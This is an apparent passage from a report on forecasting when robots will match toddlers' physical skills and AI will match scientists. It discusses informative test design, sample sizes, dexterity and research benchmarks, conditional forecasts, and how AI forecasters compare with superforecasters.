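Both intervals are wide largely because they mix views that can't all be right, so the most useful evidence would show which views to give up. A test can do that only if the views predict different results. For example, another company video of a robot folding towels gives optimists and sceptics little reason to change their dates, because both groups expected it.

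### What one test can do

Suppose a forecaster finds two views of robotics equally likely. On the fast view, robots have a 70% chance of passing a certain test next year, and on the slow view they have a 20% chance. If a robot passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fast view:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

If every robot fails, the probability drops to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%.

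Suppose the probability that robots will match toddlers by the end of 2032 is 60% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. The forecaster's estimate starts at 35%, then rises to 49% after a pass or falls to 24% after a failure. One test is useful but leaves plenty of doubt. A pass on a second, independent test with the same odds would raise the probability that the fast view is right to 92%.

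The next table compares this test with two others. The last column shows how much of the forecaster's uncertainty about which view is right each test removes on average. The measure of uncertainty is the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the fast view.

| Test | Chance of a pass (fast view / slow view) | Fast view after a pass | Fast view after a failure | Uncertainty removed |
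|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 70% / 20% | 78% | 27% | 25% |
| Another good company video | 95% / 90% | 51% | 33% | 1% |
| The whole toddler rule within a year | 3% / 0.1% | 97% | 49% | 1% |

The best tests are those that optimists expect a robot to pass and sceptics expect it to fail. A robot that passed the whole toddler rule next year would almost settle the argument, but both sides expect it to fail, so the forecaster would probably learn almost nothing from that test.

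### Better tests for robots

Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes is a good template, except that Figure chose the chores and scored them itself. An outside group could rent the homes, buy the objects, pick the chores at random on the morning of the test and publish every attempt. It could also ask two-year-olds to do the same chores.

Testing whether robots can learn a task from one demonstration would probably best distinguish between the competing forecasts, because the main reason to expect slow progress is that robots need hours of data on each chore. The testers would have to invent actions that are unlikely to appear in any training recording, such as switching on a lamp with the forehead. As in the infant study, they would also need a comparison group, in this case robots that attempt each task without seeing it done.

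A third test would measure how robots' success rate falls as physical tasks get longer. Repeating it every year would show how quickly the length of task a robot can complete doubles, which is now a guess. That length would grow 3.3-fold in a year if it doubled every seven months, but only 1.5-fold if it doubled every 20 months. Two measurements a year apart could be enough to distinguish these rates, even if each was off by 15%.

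Testers could also count the hours a robot works before a person has to step in. If a robot needs help at random moments but at a steady average rate, 24 hours without help is enough to be 95% sure that the average gap is at least eight hours. The robot has to be working throughout, because an idle robot doesn't need help. This measure is more relevant to saleable robots than to the toddler milestone, since two-year-olds often need an adult's help too.

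### How many trials are enough?

A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a perfect score on 100 trials is weak evidence of 99% reliability. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 298 trials without a failure, because a robot that fails 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score on that many (0.99^298 ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

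| What testers want to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The robot fails less than 10% of the time | 29 without a failure |
| The robot fails less than 1% of the time | About 300 without a failure |
| The robot fails less than 0.1% of the time | About 3,000 without a failure |
| A 10-point difference between robots and children (60% against 50%) | About 385 by each group |
| A 5-point difference (55% against 50%) | About 1,560 by each group |

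The last two rows assume the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm. These rows matter more for the toddler rule, which compares robots with children. Detecting a 10-point gap with 20 children would take about 19 trials per child, which is feasible over several visits. A 5-point gap would take 78 trials per child, and few two-year-olds would cooperate for that long.

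These figures also assume that the trials are independent. When testers run *m* trials in each home, *n* trials count as only about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between trials in the same home. Figure ran 14 trials per home, so if *ρ* is 0.1, its 420 trials count as about 180. Spread over 210 homes, they would count as about 380, so testers should generally add homes before they add trials per home. If a robot handles 300 towels without a failure in one laundry, that shows a failure rate below 1% only in that laundry.

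### Common tests of dexterity

Companies currently choose their own tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, propose a shared test called POMDAR. It has 18 tasks, covering 12 ways of manipulating an object in the hand and six kinds of grasp, and any laboratory can 3D-print the equipment. Rails and notches limit how most of the objects can move, so that a hand can't cheat by using gravity or the robot's arm. Each task has a score:

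score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness runs from 0 to 1, and speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time. A robot that does a task perfectly but takes five times as long as a person scores 0.84, so the score is a poor guide to whether a robot could meet the toddler rule's time limit. The human times come from six participants, and the tasks include using scissors and chopsticks, which most two-year-olds could not manage.

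So far, the scores also come from a person controlling the robot hand through motion-capture gloves. The operator did better when more of the hand's joints were free to move, but couldn't reliably keep an object suspended while turning it. Scores on two tasks were lower when a headset, rather than the gloves, tracked the operator's fingers, because its cameras often couldn't see them. The test therefore measures the hand, the equipment and the operator together, as Liconti and colleagues acknowledge.

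That is a drawback for ranking hands, but it could help forecasters. If a person can do a task through a robot hand and an AI system can't do it with the same hand, the problem is the software, which can improve quickly. If both fail, the hand may be inadequate, as Brooks would expect, although the gloves could also be the cause. Running POMDAR with both human and AI control on tasks that toddlers can do would test the disagreement about hands and data more directly than another chore video.

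Evo-DexBench tests whether skills transfer to new tasks. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Evo-DexBench* (2026), it has 30 simulated tasks in six families, and the tasks in each family use the same basic interaction. A robot learns from some tasks in a family and then gets a few demonstrations of another. Many earlier tests gave so many demonstrations of the new task that a robot could memorise it. The best method succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average. This can't be fairly compared with Generalist's 59% after one demonstration, because Evo-DexBench uses a five-fingered hand and only 1,248 demonstrations, and its developers have yet to test large foundation models.

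Simulation makes such tests easy to repeat, but it leaves out much of what makes handling objects hard. Le Fil Robotique also describes ManipArena, which has 20 tasks for real robots, and reports that simulators poorly reproduce perception errors, contact physics, delays and imperfect calibration. POMDAR's simulated version needed a separate controller to imitate the motion of a screw thread. Simulated results can show that one learning method transfers better than another, but not that a robot will get the lid off a real jar.

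A third proposal, DexBench, is based on jobs in factories, warehouses and services. *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, by Ryu, Ahn and Cho, describes the test, which is unrelated to Evo-DexBench despite the similar name. It divides manual work into 18 basic actions and combines them into about 80 test cases, graded by how difficult the object is to control and what kind of skill the task takes. All three work for RLWRLD, which develops dexterous robots, so outsiders would need to run the test before buyers could rely on it. DexBench would also be a better guide to factory workers' skills than to toddlers', because toddlers seldom do tasks such as seating an electrical connector.

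### Better tests for research

The nonprofit First Proof (2026) ran the best-designed public test of AI on research problems. In October it gave five AI systems ten problems from mathematics and statistics that looked unsolved, but for which people already had solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them, and wrong answers lost points. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

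For the June round, ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). This guards against contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers in training. The organisers had run a trial round in February, but they didn't check the results officially and couldn't tell whether people had helped the AI.

Seeing whether AI can solve another round of similar problems would narrow the scientist forecast very little. Each of the ten problems in October was solved by at least one system, and both optimists and sceptics now expect AI to do well on such tests. The writing grades in First Proof's next round, in January 2027, should be more informative, because the scientist rule also depends on the quality of the papers. So far, experts have judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's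 answers got negative average marks for exposition.

Choosing questions and running studies need other tests. Four designs would each cover a different part of the job:

- **Blinded comparison of proposals.** Scientists and AI systems write proposals for the same budget, an editor removes differences in style, and specialists choose between them in pairs. Detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 200 pairs, more than twice as many as TASTE has. Ideally a funder would then carry out a random sample of both kinds, because specialists can be wrong about what will work.
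- **Prediction of results.** Before a laboratory runs an experiment, AI systems and specialists give probabilities for the possible outcomes. This is cheap and can produce hundreds of scores in a few months. It tests judgement fairly directly, because a scientist who can't predict which experiments will work will waste money on the wrong ones.
- **Independent replication.** Other laboratories repeat a random sample of findings by AI and by people. If 60% of human findings hold up and 40% of AI findings do, it would take about 95 of each to show the difference reliably.
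- **Long projects without steering.** An AI system gets a field, a budget and a month, and the organisers record every message a person sends it. As Matthew Schwartz's physics project with Claude showed, a finished paper can hide a great deal of human help.

Contamination and selective reporting could spoil all four.

| Design | How contamination could mislead | How selective reporting could mislead |
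|---|---|---|
| Comparison of proposals | The model repeats an idea from a preprint or grant application | The developer generates 1,000 proposals and a person submits the best |
| Prediction of results | The result is already online | The test includes only published experiments, which more often found an effect |
| Independent replication | The finding holds up because someone had already discovered it | The developer announces the one success and omits the failures |
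| Long projects | The model has seen an earlier solution to the same problem | The developer restarts failed projects and reports only the last attempt |

The evidence in the second row can make a useless forecaster look skilled. If laboratories find an effect in 40% of their experiments but in 80% of those they publish, a model that always predicts an effect will be right 80% of the time on the published ones. Registering every experiment before it starts and publishing all the results would prevent this selective reporting. Contamination is harder to rule out, but the results of experiments that nobody has run yet can't be in the training data.

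### Agreeing in advance what would change the dates

After a surprising result, people can nearly always explain why it fits what they already thought. Conditional forecasts make this harder because forecasters write down a date or probability for each possible result before the test, and these must be consistent with their original forecast. In the example above, a pass has a 45% chance, so the forecasts of 49% after a pass and 24% after a failure have a weighted average of about 35%, which matches the original forecast. Someone who says a pass would raise their probability but a failure wouldn't lower it has made a mistake.

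In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for informative questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms.

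Even so, the best question provided only about 6% as much information as learning the final answer would. The popular question about when machines would match human intelligence provided 0.14%. These figures are rough because they come from eight forecasters' quick judgements about unlikely events. They also concern forecasts of whether AI will kill everyone, and results about AI's abilities should be more useful for forecasting when AI will reach a given ability.

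People who disagree may also have trouble finding a test that would settle anything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, and progress in many AI abilities made little difference. But both groups already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so they mostly disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

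The 2025 pilot study on the pace of AI research also used conditional forecasts, which shifted the superforecasters' estimates but hardly changed the experts'. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on the dates of the two milestones. LEAP could run one by asking its panelists, before an independent robot trial, what median date they would give if the robot passed and what date if it failed. Later survey waves would show whether the panelists changed their forecasts as they had said they would.

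### Can AI forecasters help?

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that makes it search for evidence, consider a question several times and combine the answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems performed statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

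Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself had warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspected that the AI models were copying the current market price, because they can see it and one older model's answers had followed it almost exactly.

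Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much forecasters improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The leading systems do more research than these basic models, so they may depend less on the price.

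A more recent comparison also shows a near tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

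So the best AI forecasters are probably about as good as very good human ones on questions like these, but the questions are short-term. In the spring contest, according to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions concerned events between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same point about ForecastBench, where the questions with known answers are mostly those with the nearest deadlines. Careful reading of polls and news helps forecast an election two months away, but a forecast of when a robot will match a toddler depends more on which trend or comparison to trust, and more reading can't settle that choice.

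Old long-range questions are a poor test of today's AI forecasters, because the models' training data includes the outcomes. A developer could test a model whose training data ended in 2020, but it would be much weaker than current ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters, but expresses doubt about its skill on long-term and very unusual events. It adds that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, so matching superforecasters may not be enough for forecasting AI progress.

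AI forecasters can still help with the laborious work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had argued that such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. An AI forecaster could estimate how likely each test result is under the fast and slow views, and do this every month for hundreds of possible tests. Most of those tests would have results within a year or so, which is close to the range where AI forecasters have a track record. People would still have to decide how far each result should move a forecast date in the 2030s.

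### Which results to watch

The rankings below favour tests on which the views disagree, with results within a year or two, that a developer would find hard to rig. The order and thresholds are judgements. For a toddler's physical skills:

| Rank | Indicator | Points to earlier dates | Points to later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented actions after one demonstration, in unseen homes, scored by outsiders | Robots succeed about as often as two-year-olds by the end of 2027 | Robots do little better than they would without the demonstration |
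| 2 | Length of physical task completed, measured every year | It doubles in seven months or less | It takes 20 months or more to double |
| 3 | Familiar chores in unseen homes, scored by outsiders | Success is well above Figure's 56% | Success is far below 56% |
| 4 | Dexterity tests with both human and AI control | AI does nearly as well as a human operator with the same hand | Both fail at things toddlers can do |
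| 5 | Hours of active work between interventions | A full day or more | Less than an hour |
| 6 | Transfer to new tasks in simulation | Large gains that also appear on real robots | Gains that disappear on real robots |

Evidence about familiar chores would narrow the forecasts less than evidence about new actions. Figure has already shown some success with familiar chores, so forecasts of fast and slow progress differ less on what will happen next.

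For scientist-level research ability, replication would be the most convincing evidence, but it ranks fourth because it is slow. Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research rank fifth because they are more relevant to the pace of progress than to the rest of a scientist's job. Of these measures, Lifland and colleagues find the speed-up of programmers easier to interpret than time horizons, because they are less uncertain about what level would mean that coding is fully automated.

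| Rank | Indicator | Points to earlier dates | Points to later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month-long projects without steering in an experimental science, graded blind beside scientists' work | Specialists prefer the AI's paper at least a third of the time by the end of 2027 | Most projects fail or contain invented results |
| 2 | Blinded comparison of at least 200 pairs of proposals | Specialists prefer the AI's proposal about half the time | They prefer the scientist's at least two-thirds of the time, with no improvement in newer models |
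| 3 | Predictions of laboratory results, registered in advance | AI beats specialists in several fields | AI does no better than always giving the average success rate |
| 4 | Independent replication of a random sample of findings | AI's findings hold up as often as scientists' | They hold up much less often |
| 5 | Speed-up of research at AI companies | Other companies match the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic | Anthropic's own pace falls back |
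| 6 | Software tasks of eight hours, completed 80% of the time | AI reaches this by mid-2027 | AI has not reached it by 2029 |
| 7 | More proofs of famous conjectures | Little effect, because both views expect them | A long drought would be a mild surprise |
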